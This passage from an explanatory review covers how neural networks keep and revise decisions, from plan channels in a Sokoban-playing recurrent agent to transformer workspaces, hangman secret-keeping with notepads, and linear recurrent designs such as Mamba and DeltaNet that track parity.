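Across 24,000 tests on hard levels, the box then moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have stuck a box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a mistake, the rate rose to 82.5%. The network may have overridden edits that would have led to bad moves. The researchers also suggest that some edits failed because they changed only one square, while the activations for the rest of the board still held the old plan.

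Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed entire routes in a separately trained agent. They built 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target, and 200 in which the agent itself had such a choice. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added a "never" signal along the short route and a direction signal at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Interventions in the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of the agent-route levels and 80.6% of the box-route levels. Signals of the same size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

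### Time to think

If the state holds a plan that is still being built, extra computation should improve the plan even while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks of computation, and read the plan after each tick. On average over 1,000 attempts, the plan steadily got better at predicting what the agent went on to do.

They then built levels with a trap. One box and its target are at the far end of a corridor. A second target is in the entrance, with another box and the agent right beside it. Pushing that box onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. During those steps, the planned route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for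 the nearby box changed only when the route reached the entrance.

In the copy trained by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps raised success on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have them. But success fell slightly beyond 16 extra steps, and the agent failed one level only when it had 32 or more.

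The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was worse than usual. The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at comparable moments without one. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere.

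Several experiments support the idea that the agent paces to give the network time to compute. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and it partly replaced walking in circles with waiting.

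The paper describes most cycles as deliberate, which is too strong if it means that the network represents a decision to wait. A probe for whether the agent was pacing scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always predicting yes. Training rewarded a habit of moving about harmlessly while the plan was poor, and that habit could work without the network representing its purpose.

### How a route grows, competes and fails

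In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes, and the paper calls these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box on that square will go right.

One of their boards has a box with two equally good routes to its target. This sketch simplifies the layout, with B for the box, T for the target and arrows for the pushes:

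```
 Down first            Right first

 B  .  .  .            B  >  >  v
 v  .  .  .            .  .  .  v
 >  >  >  T            .  .  .  T
```

First, the weights that take the board as input put small positive values next to the box and the target. Other weights, called extension kernels, then extend the route from these squares. If "down" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates "down" at the square below, and a backward kernel activates it at the square above. The route grows from the box and the target at the same time until the two parts meet. Other kernels let the route turn, but they are weaker, so it continues straight where it can. Walls and targets add negative values that stop the route from growing too far.

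Both routes are visible in the state during the first step. They conflict on the box's square, where one route goes down and the other goes right. The channel for each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the other. During the second step, the "down" channel wins because its self-strengthening weights are slightly larger. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

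A toy rule shows how a near tie can end this way. Let d and r be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square, kept between 0 and 1, and at every tick let

d ← 1.5d − 0.5r  and  r ← 1.5r − 0.5d

If the two values start at 0.52 and 0.50, the gap between them doubles at each tick. The values are 0.83 and 0.19 after five ticks, and 1 and 0 after six. If something then raises r from 0 to 0.3, it returns to 0 one tick later. The winning direction is an attractor, and the competition resembles the one between the two groups of neurons in Wang's model of decision-making.

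Unlike Wang's model, the Sokoban network can undo the result by itself. On a larger board that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a route growing backwards from the target came to a fork. It continued straight, because straight extension is stronger, then turned at a wall and reached a dead end. The wall there produced a strong negative value. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so this value spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the fork. The other branch then became active and joined the route growing from the box.

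In the toy rule, suppose that "down" has won, but a dead end then subtracts 1 from d at every tick while the alternative route adds 0.3 to r. After two ticks "right" is ahead, and after five it has reached 1. The network's own computation about the route moves the state out of its attractor, while the board stays the same.

To test whether negative values cause the pruning, the researchers forced the values at the dead end to be positive. The network then kept a route that ran through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Forcing that value to be positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, which hold pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps away. The figure for short-term channels was 48.9%, probably because negative values there also play a role in the competition between directions.

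Long-term channels also handle cases where two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, while the earlier push suppresses it in the short-term channels. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the suppression ends and the later push moves into a short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on the values these channels carry over time by erasing them and letting the network recompute them from the board alone. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

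They then changed the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. Their scores are below, next to the best-case scores of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
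| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because the next-action channels lie just before the output and hold only the next move. The 86.3% score for box paths is more informative about plans. Agent paths score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

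### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, as they define search. They had seen one plan replace another, but had not found the network holding two plans at once or comparing plans by value. One probe could recover the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they suspected that the probe was just counting the squares the agent was going to cross. They could not find separate values for separate plans.

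The 2025 paper changes part of this picture by showing two routes active together and the weights through which they compete. It compares the strength of a route's activation to an estimate of how good the route is, but its own experiment shows a limit to this comparison. The network started with two partly built routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The longer route won. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. The network normally picks short routes because they are complete sooner. Its activations don't record length, even though training penalized every step.

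Bush and colleagues use a looser definition of planning, which requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. In one of their examples, the network planned to push a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box, and dropped that plan before the agent moved. Both groups describe real behaviour and disagree mostly about what to call it. The network generates alternatives and removes routes that cannot work, but nobody has shown that it compares two workable routes by the reward each would bring.

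### The four tests

The network meets the *control* criterion most clearly. When researchers replaced a stored route with another, the agent usually followed the new one, sometimes for a whole level.

The network also passes *revision*, though it receives the same picture of the board at each extra step rather than blank input. The picture adds no new information, yet the plan still changes, often for the better. Kavka's toxin puzzle involves a decision that further thought can overturn after the facts are in, and the corridor levels are a small mechanical example of such a decision.

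For *persistence*, the erasure experiment is better evidence than the probes. The network could see the whole board throughout, so it could have worked out its plan again at every step, yet its success fell sharply when erasure forced it to. The plan persists in the activations, which satisfies the strict reading of the test. It survives mainly because the recurrent weights keep rebuilding it from the network's output values, h, whereas the design of an LSTM would suggest that the protected cell values preserve it. Replacing the cell values with their averages at the start of each step reduced the network's success by only 21%, while doing the same to h left it unable to solve any level. The rebuilding sometimes fails. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still planned routes for the boxes, but in some levels the finished plan later vanished.

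The evidence on *stability* is mixed. Competition between routes restores a winner after a small disturbance, which is the active kind of stability that Makowski distinguishes from inertia. But on one board with two equally good paths, the agent went three steps to the right, came back and went left. A single change to its state at the start was enough to make it keep to one side. On a nearly empty board, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped, and the agent switched to a shorter one. The network had not arrived at the roundabout route by itself, so the switch may have been a recovery rather than a failure of stability.

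Bush and colleagues also changed the board while the agent was playing. In all five of their published examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples out of five. This is somewhat like Bratman's planner, who reconsiders a plan that has become impossible but needn't do so for a slightly better alternative. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. Ten hand-built examples can't establish that, and the network may have failed to detect some of the openings. All these disturbances altered the plan or the board, so they don't test how well a plan would survive irrelevant distractions.

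### Limits of the case

A plan in this network concerns one level and lasts at most one attempt, which in these tests ended after 120 steps. The goal of putting boxes on targets came from training, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network could set it aside. Once a level becomes unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out. The network chooses only which box goes where and by what route. These are decisions about means. Much of Bratman's theory concerns such decisions, but in his theory the person has usually also decided on the end.

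The network fails on zigzag boards of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it has to compute, because a route's activation fades as the route grows. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. On a different board, of 40 by 40, with a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The findings therefore do not depend on a single training run, but all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

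The 2024 paper also examined a ResNet, a feedforward network that carries nothing from one move to the next. A probe predicted its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the recurrent network, though on easier levels. Bush and colleagues found that a similar network refines its plan from layer to layer, and that changing the plan in an early layer redirects the agent. Even without recurrence, a network can therefore have a plan that controls its actions, but it needs something like recurrence to keep improving that plan over several moves. The ResNet did not improve its plan with further steps, and it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network, which had less than half as many parameters.

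The ResNet computes its plan again at every move, so it can follow a route to the end without storing a decision. Part of the information it needs is in the position on the board. After the agent pushes a box down one square, it is standing in the right place to push it down again, so a new calculation will tend to favour continuing. When a player picks a secret number between 1 and 100, nothing outside the player records the choice.

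## How a transformer carries state without recurrence

A transformer has no state that it updates in place, but it can keep a secret number in three ways. It can look up earlier results in the context cache, pass results up through its layers while it processes a token, or write the number down as text and read it back. Each way is limited, because the network can't rewrite the cache, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and text lasts only as long as the surrounding program keeps it.

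### How the layers run out

The argument of Mozer and colleagues concerns the activations that rise through the layers. Suppose a ball is under cup 1 of three cups, and a text lists four swaps. The ball moves to cup 2, then to cup 3, back to cup 1 and finally to cup 2. If the network follows the swaps one at a time, the ball's position appears in these places:

```
 layer 4                                     cup 2
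 layer 3                          cup 1
 layer 2               cup 3
 layer 1    cup 2
          swap 1-2   swap 2-3   swap 1-3   swap 1-2
```

Layer 1 can work out the result of the first swap. The second swap depends on that result, and attention in any layer reads only what the layer below produced at earlier tokens, so layer 2 is the first that can use it. Each further swap requires another layer, so a network with four layers runs out after the fourth swap.

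A result can cause problems long before a transformer runs out of layers, because layers below the one that produced it can't use it at later tokens. In one exchange that Mozer and colleagues reproduce, a user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The user asked about footwear, and the model advised against sandals at a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, the model answered that he very likely would.

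Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with earlier experiments on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B. In its lower layers, the activations at an ambiguous word like "bank" mixed both meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to one. If the network resolves "bank" to mean a riverbank in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 still use the mixed meaning at every later token and may connect it with cash machines. Layers above the sixth can retrieve the right meaning, but it may arrive after the answer has begun to form. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered correctly, and newer models make this error much less often.

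### What the rising activations hold

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed intermediate results appearing in order across the layers of Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the model the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires it to find 21, then 42, then 49. On a scale where 0 is the bottom layer and 100 the top, the three numbers separated at around layer 71, where 21 ranked first. Then 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

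To read these numbers, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations, h, alters the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues call the contents they read this way a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

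In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace lay roughly between layers 38 and 92. It typically held about 25 active word directions at a time and accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at a time.

These contents affect what the model does. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's workspace contained "spider", though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

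In one experiment on something like planning, the model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", and "fight" was in the workspace at the start of the second line. The model wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it. This is good evidence that the planned word controlled the output, but weaker evidence that it persisted, because the researchers made the swap at every token. The model might have carried "fight" forward from the start of the line, or it might have computed it again at each token from the same text.

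Another experiment shows more clearly that the cache can carry unwritten content. While the model read a user's message, the researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. When the model later reported whether it had detected an implanted thought, it named the right word in most trials, although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Attention heads are the parallel units that perform attention in a layer. Disabling the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that best relay such content from token to token reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads caused no drop. The word survived in the activations alone, although the researchers chose it rather than the model.

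*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) cautions that changing a candidate workspace in a large model leaves other pathways open. Gurnee and colleagues tested one such pathway on 90 two-step questions. When they swapped only the part of an idea's activation outside the workspace, the answer changed in 28% of cases. When they also held the workspace contents fixed, it changed in 6%, so most of the outside part's effect passed through the workspace.

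Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note close similarities to the workspace in the human brain. One large difference is that recurrent loops in the brain can sustain a thought indefinitely, whereas the broadcast Gurnee and colleagues describe happens in a single pass through the layers. For any longer deliberation, they write, the model has to put intermediate results into text.

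### Looking back instead of keeping track

A transformer runs out of layers only if it has to work through the updates one by one, and often it doesn't. Mozer and colleagues point out that Bengio's test for recurrent networks, in which a neuron had to remember a sequence's class through a long stretch of noise, is trivial for a transformer because, at the end of the sequence, attention can look up the first few inputs. Similarly, if a story has Mary walk to the kitchen, then the garden, then the hall, a transformer needs only the latest sentence about her to find her position.

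The guessing game is also a lookup problem for a player who has chosen no number. The remaining range runs from just above the highest guess that got "higher" to just below the lowest guess that got "lower". In the game where Gemini 3 contradicted itself, 41 had already got "lower", so 70 had to get the same answer, and one lookup was enough to find this. A shortage of layers therefore doesn't explain the mistake, even though Mozer and colleagues use the game to introduce their argument.

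The cups are harder, because no single sentence says where the ball is. But a network can combine neighbouring updates before it knows the state they apply to. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Mozer and colleagues describe a solution in which the first layer finds the parity of each pair, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. For eight bits it goes like this, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

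```
 input      1   0   1   1   0   1   0   0
 layer 1      1       0       1       0
 layer 2          1               1
 layer 3                  0
```

The row contains four 1s, so the answer is even. Going through the bits in order would take eight updates, but this method takes three layers. In general, n bits need about log2(n) layers, or about 10 for a thousand bits and 20 for a million.

The same method works for the cups if the network treats each swap as a table of where things go. The first two swaps together move the contents of cup 1 to cup 3, cup 2 to cup 1, and cup 3 to cup 2. The last two swaps happen to have the same combined effect. Applying that table twice takes the ball from cup 1 to cup 3 and then to cup 2, so the network needs two layers instead of four.

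Tables like this are small when there are few possible states, but a table for a whole chessboard would be impossibly large. A network can reduce the problem by tracking different parts of the state separately. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that about log n layers are enough for a broad class of tracking problems, but they add that these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

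### The cost of learning a shortcut

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data small networks need to learn to add numbers on a clock with m hours. When m is two, this task is parity. Over more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set in each setting that let a network learn the task in at least one of 15 attempts. The test sequences were new but no longer than the training sequences, so the networks didn't have to generalize to longer ones.

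The table gives some results for parity, with sequences of mixed lengths. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM one.

| Network | What training supplied | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | Final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer | Answer so far, at every bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
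| LSTM | Answer so far, at every bit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer had enough layers for the pairwise method, which needs only five for 30 bits, so the difficulty was in learning a solution, at least when the lengths varied. Transformers could learn the task fairly efficiently when the length was fixed.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the gap to a recurrent network's use of the same weights to update its state at every step. Such a network can't go back to earlier inputs, so it has to fold each one into its state as it arrives. For parity, it needs to learn only how each of two inputs changes each of two states. A single 30-bit sequence with an answer at every step provides 30 examples of those four cases, and whatever the network learns at step 3 also applies at step 30. The researchers compare this to the induction step in a mathematical proof. A transformer can instead compute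 each answer from the whole history, and it doesn't have to use the same method for 7 inputs as for 8.

To check this, they compared the total data needed to train a separate network for each length with the data needed to train one network on all the lengths. The sharing factor is the first amount divided by the second, and a value well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For clock addition with m = 5, the factor was well above 1 for the recurrent networks except when they had to write out the steps after the whole sequence had ended. For the transformer, it never rose much above 1. When the transformer wrote out its steps, the factor was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed about three and a half times as much data as the separate networks combined.

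The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open how far the pattern applies to tasks such as running code or controlling a robot. Large language models are also trained on far more text than any of these networks were. Still, the experiments suggest that a transformer can track a state well on sequences of the lengths it was trained on without having learned a general rule for updating that state.

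### Writing results down

When a model writes "the ball is under cup 2" and reads it back, the result re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so all the layers are available for the next swap. The model can make as many updates in order as the text has room for, although it has to put each one into words.

In experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the transformer needed far fewer training sequences when it could write out its intermediate results. For clock addition with m = 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, it needed 2 million training sequences when it had to give each running total as the number arrived, but only 1,700 when it could write the totals afterwards and read its own earlier ones. The LSTM needed only 80 sequences to give totals on arrival, but 68,100 to write them afterwards. To write them afterwards, it had to start again from the first number after reading the whole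 sequence, and a state of limited size may no longer contain that number.

Written reasoning also reduces how much a model has to carry in its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active contents of Sonnet 4.5's workspace, the model's performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its workspace.

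Mozer and colleagues accept that writing gets around the depth limit, but they call it a "cop out" for everyday inferences. They argue that a person may talk through a calculus problem but doesn't need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related. A written token also carries much less information than the activations that produced it. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers.

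Their objection is mainly about efficiency. A more serious problem for persistence is that a model's written reasoning may disappear between conversation turns.

### A secret word in hangman

In hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model which sees only the public conversation can't reliably host the game. Suppose the board shows a six-letter word beginning with p, and the player asks whether it contains a z. The answer is yes if the secret is "puzzle" and no if it is "planet". The public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives each reply with the same probability and can't reliably be right in both.

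The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model whose weights always led it to "planet" could host consistently without storing anything, and "planet" was the favourite word of one model in the study. The proof also applies to an LSTM that reads only the public conversation, because it computes its state from that conversation. These models lack a choice that could have gone otherwise and then persists. In Wang's model of decision-making, random background activity can determine the choice, and an attractor then holds it. A language model's randomness normally enters when a program picks the next token, so a random choice has to be written as text, and something has to keep that text.

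Baldelli and colleagues then tested whether models could keep a secret. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches, which can't be done with a human host. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed and had not given the secret away earlier.

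This can expose a host that has no secret word and only keeps its answers consistent. Such a host may appear consistent in a single conversation, but across the branches it is likely to accept several words or none. In hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often accepted several words, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B tended to reject them all.

The researchers tested four open-weight models, running each combination of model, task and memory 50 times. In the second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

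| What the model could read | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Public conversation and retrieved memories (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Its own private reasoning from earlier turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notepad, updated when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notepad, updated after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The notepad scores are for the version in which each update replaced the whole text. The retrieval systems did badly because they stored the wrong things. One had recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter h and that the game allowed six lives, but not the secret word. A notepad from another run listed the word "planet", the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left. Notepads usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the accumulated private reasoning. Qwen3 32B,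 which tended to give the illness away in conversation, had the lowest score in the last row, 18%.

Commercial chatbots had the same problem in November 2025. Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" in its private reasoning and displayed six blanks. The interface then discarded that reasoning, which Baldelli and colleagues describe as normal practice. When the user asked for an A, Gemini 3's new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it replied that there was no A. Discarded reasoning may also explain why Gemini 3 chose 42 in another game and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. Mozer and colleagues treat that error as a failure of control, in which the model didn't use a number that was still in its input. If the interface had dropped the number between turns, the error was a failure of persistence instead.

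### The four tests in hangman

Models that read only the public conversation and models with retrieval memory both fail on *persistence*. They have no decision in place, so the other tests cannot be applied.

Models that keep their private reasoning or a notepad meet the persistence criterion if written text counts as persistent state, but they don't meet it on the strict reading. The implanted "lightning" comes closer to meeting the strict reading, although it wasn't a decision.

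The evidence for control is good. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12% of hangman runs without a notepad and 98% with one, so the notepad clearly affected its answers. An easy and more direct test would be to change "planet" to "puzzle" in the notepad and see whether the answers changed to match.

The same model with a notepad scored between 96% and 98% on *stability*, whether the branches began after two, four, six or eight turns. The letter guesses in between are mild distractions, and the model had no good reason to change its word in any run.

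Hangman can't test revision, because a host who changes the word is breaking the rules. The notepad makes revision possible, and its design fits Holton's distinction between rehearsing a resolution and revising it. In the version that updates the notepad after every turn, the part of the program that produces the reply can read the notepad but not change it, and a separate step updates it. But when that step replaces the whole text, the secret survives only if the model copies it correctly each time.

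### Long tasks

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using a metric called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

A model's time horizon measures how long a person would need for the same tasks, so a long one doesn't show that the model held any one decision for that long. Models also do long tasks inside what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. This is a program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its state. It can make a goal last for the whole task by keeping it in a file or putting it back into the prompt. The companies behind the leading models mostly don't publish their architectures, so outsiders usually can't tell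 whether a model with a long time horizon works without recurrence.

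## Linear recurrences and which changes they can track

Transformers displaced the LSTM partly because they train faster. To train on a text of 4,096 tokens, a classical recurrent network must compute 4,096 states one after another and then work back through them. Training chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a long sequence of small steps leaves most of that capacity idle.

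Many newer recurrent networks avoid the wait by removing the nonlinear function from the update:

S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t

The state S can be a single number or a list or table of numbers. The matrix A_t transforms the old state, and b_t adds new content. The network computes both from the current input, possibly with nonlinear functions, so the update need only be linear in the old state. The network also has ordinary nonlinear layers between its recurrent ones.

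### Combining steps in pairs

A linear update lets a computer merge neighbouring steps in advance, much as a transformer can combine swaps of the cups. Here are four steps for a state that is a single number s:

```
 step 1      step 2        step 3      step 4
 0.5s + 1    s + 4         0.5s        s + 2
      \       /                \       /
      0.5s + 5                 0.5s + 2
             \                 /
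                0.25s + 4.5
```

The computer combines both pairs at the same time and then merges the results. If s starts at 10, applying the steps in order gives 6, 10, 5 and 7. The merged step gives 0.25 × 10 + 4.5, which is also 7. The same method gives the states in between. To get the third state, the computer combines the first pair's result with step 3, which gives 0.25s + 2.5, or 5 when s is 10.

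Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, give the general rule. A step with A_1 and b_1, followed by one with A_2 and b_2, equals a single step with

A = A_2 A_1  and  b = A_2 b_1 + b_2

The merged step has the same form as the original steps, so the computer can keep merging, and 4,096 steps take 12 rounds. Two tanh updates in a row don't reduce to one tanh update, so the method doesn't work directly for the Elman network or the LSTM.

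Merging two full 1,000-by-1,000 matrices means multiplying them, which takes a billion multiplications of individual entries. It takes only 1,000 if both matrices are diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the main diagonal. Designers therefore restrict the form of A_t, and that restriction determines which changes the state can track.

### Adding, fading and erasing

The simplest of these designs, linear attention, uses a table of numbers as its memory. Each token produces a key k and a value v, as in a transformer, and the network adds their product to the table:

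S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of k vᵀ is the i-th number of k times the j-th number of v. A key of 64 numbers and a value of 16 therefore fill a table of 1,024 entries, so the state can be large without requiring many weights. Multiplying the table by a key retrieves the value the network stored under that key.

This rule can only add to what the table already holds. Suppose the ball is under cup 1, so the table holds 1 under the key for "ball". If the ball then moves to cup 3, the network adds 3 under the same key, and the next lookup returns 4 instead of 3.

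*Mamba*, a design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, makes old content fade. Leaving out some details, each number in its state follows

s_t = exp(−cΔ_t) s_{t-1} + Δ_t k_t x_t

Here c is a positive constant that the network learns, and Δ_t is a positive number that it computes from the current input. With c at 1 and Δ at 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old value and the new input is multiplied by 0.01. With Δ at 3, the state keeps only 5% of its old value and the new input is multiplied by 3. Δ therefore controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new input is added, which an LSTM controls with separate forget and input gates. The matrix A_t is diagonal because no number in the state depends on the past values of the others.

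*DeltaNet* erases before it writes:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, and the key has length 1. The rule looks up the table's entry under the key, removes a fraction β of it and adds the same fraction of the new value. With β at 1, the entry for the ball changes from 1 to 3, and with β at 0.5, it changes to 2. Entries under keys at right angles to this one stay the same. A network with this rule can replace one decision without disturbing the others, whereas Mamba has to fade everything stored in the same numbers.

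The delta rule can clear only one key at a time, so an outdated entry stays until the network uses its key again. *Gated DeltaNet* multiplies the whole old state by a factor α between 0 and 1:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The network can then clear the entire table when, say, a text changes subject. *RWKV-7* replaces the single α with a separate decay for each row, w:

S_t = (diag(w_t) − λ_t κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) S_{t-1} + k̃_t v_tᵀ

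It also uses separate keys for removing (κ) and writing (k̃). The list a_t adjusts each entry of the removal (⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry), and λ_t scales the removal. In all three designs, A_t is a diagonal matrix minus the outer product of two lists, which keeps the computation manageable while letting one part of the state affect another.

Terzić and colleagues use a different form of matrix, the product of a diagonal matrix and a matrix with a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere. The second matrix moves entries around, as swapping cups does. Multiplying two matrices of this form gives another of the same form and takes about as much computation as multiplying two diagonal matrices. This design is usually called permutation-diagonal.

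### Parity with one number

Parity shows how much the form of A_t matters. A single number is enough to track whether the count of 1s is odd or even. Start at 1, multiply by −1 at each 1 and multiply by +1 at each 0. For the eight bits that a transformer combined in three layers, this gives:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
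| State | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state ends at 1, so the number of 1s is even. The method works for a row of any length.

Mamba can't track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, because it multiplies its state by a factor that always lies between 0 and 1. If every bit is a 1, the network applies the same update at every step, multiplying the state by a and adding b, while the correct answer keeps alternating. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. With both at 1, it goes 1, 2, 3, 4, and the numbers eventually outgrow the computer's precision. With any factor of zero or more, the state can't alternate, because it moves in one direction or stays put until rounding makes successive states identical.

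Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this limit holds for any fixed number of layers. It also applies to non-diagonal matrices whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative, such as those in the standard DeltaNet. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, reached a matching result for diagonal networks with non-negative factors and fixed precision. If such a network reads the same letter repeatedly, its output must eventually stop changing, so it can't show whether the number of letters is even.

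As a remedy, Grazzi and colleagues propose replacing each factor s with 2s − 1 in Mamba and doubling β in DeltaNet. Both changes let eigenvalues range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and neither adds computation. Because no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size, the state still can't explode. They trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The second task is arithmetic with remainders, without brackets.

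| Network | Parity | Arithmetic with remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 | 0.787 |

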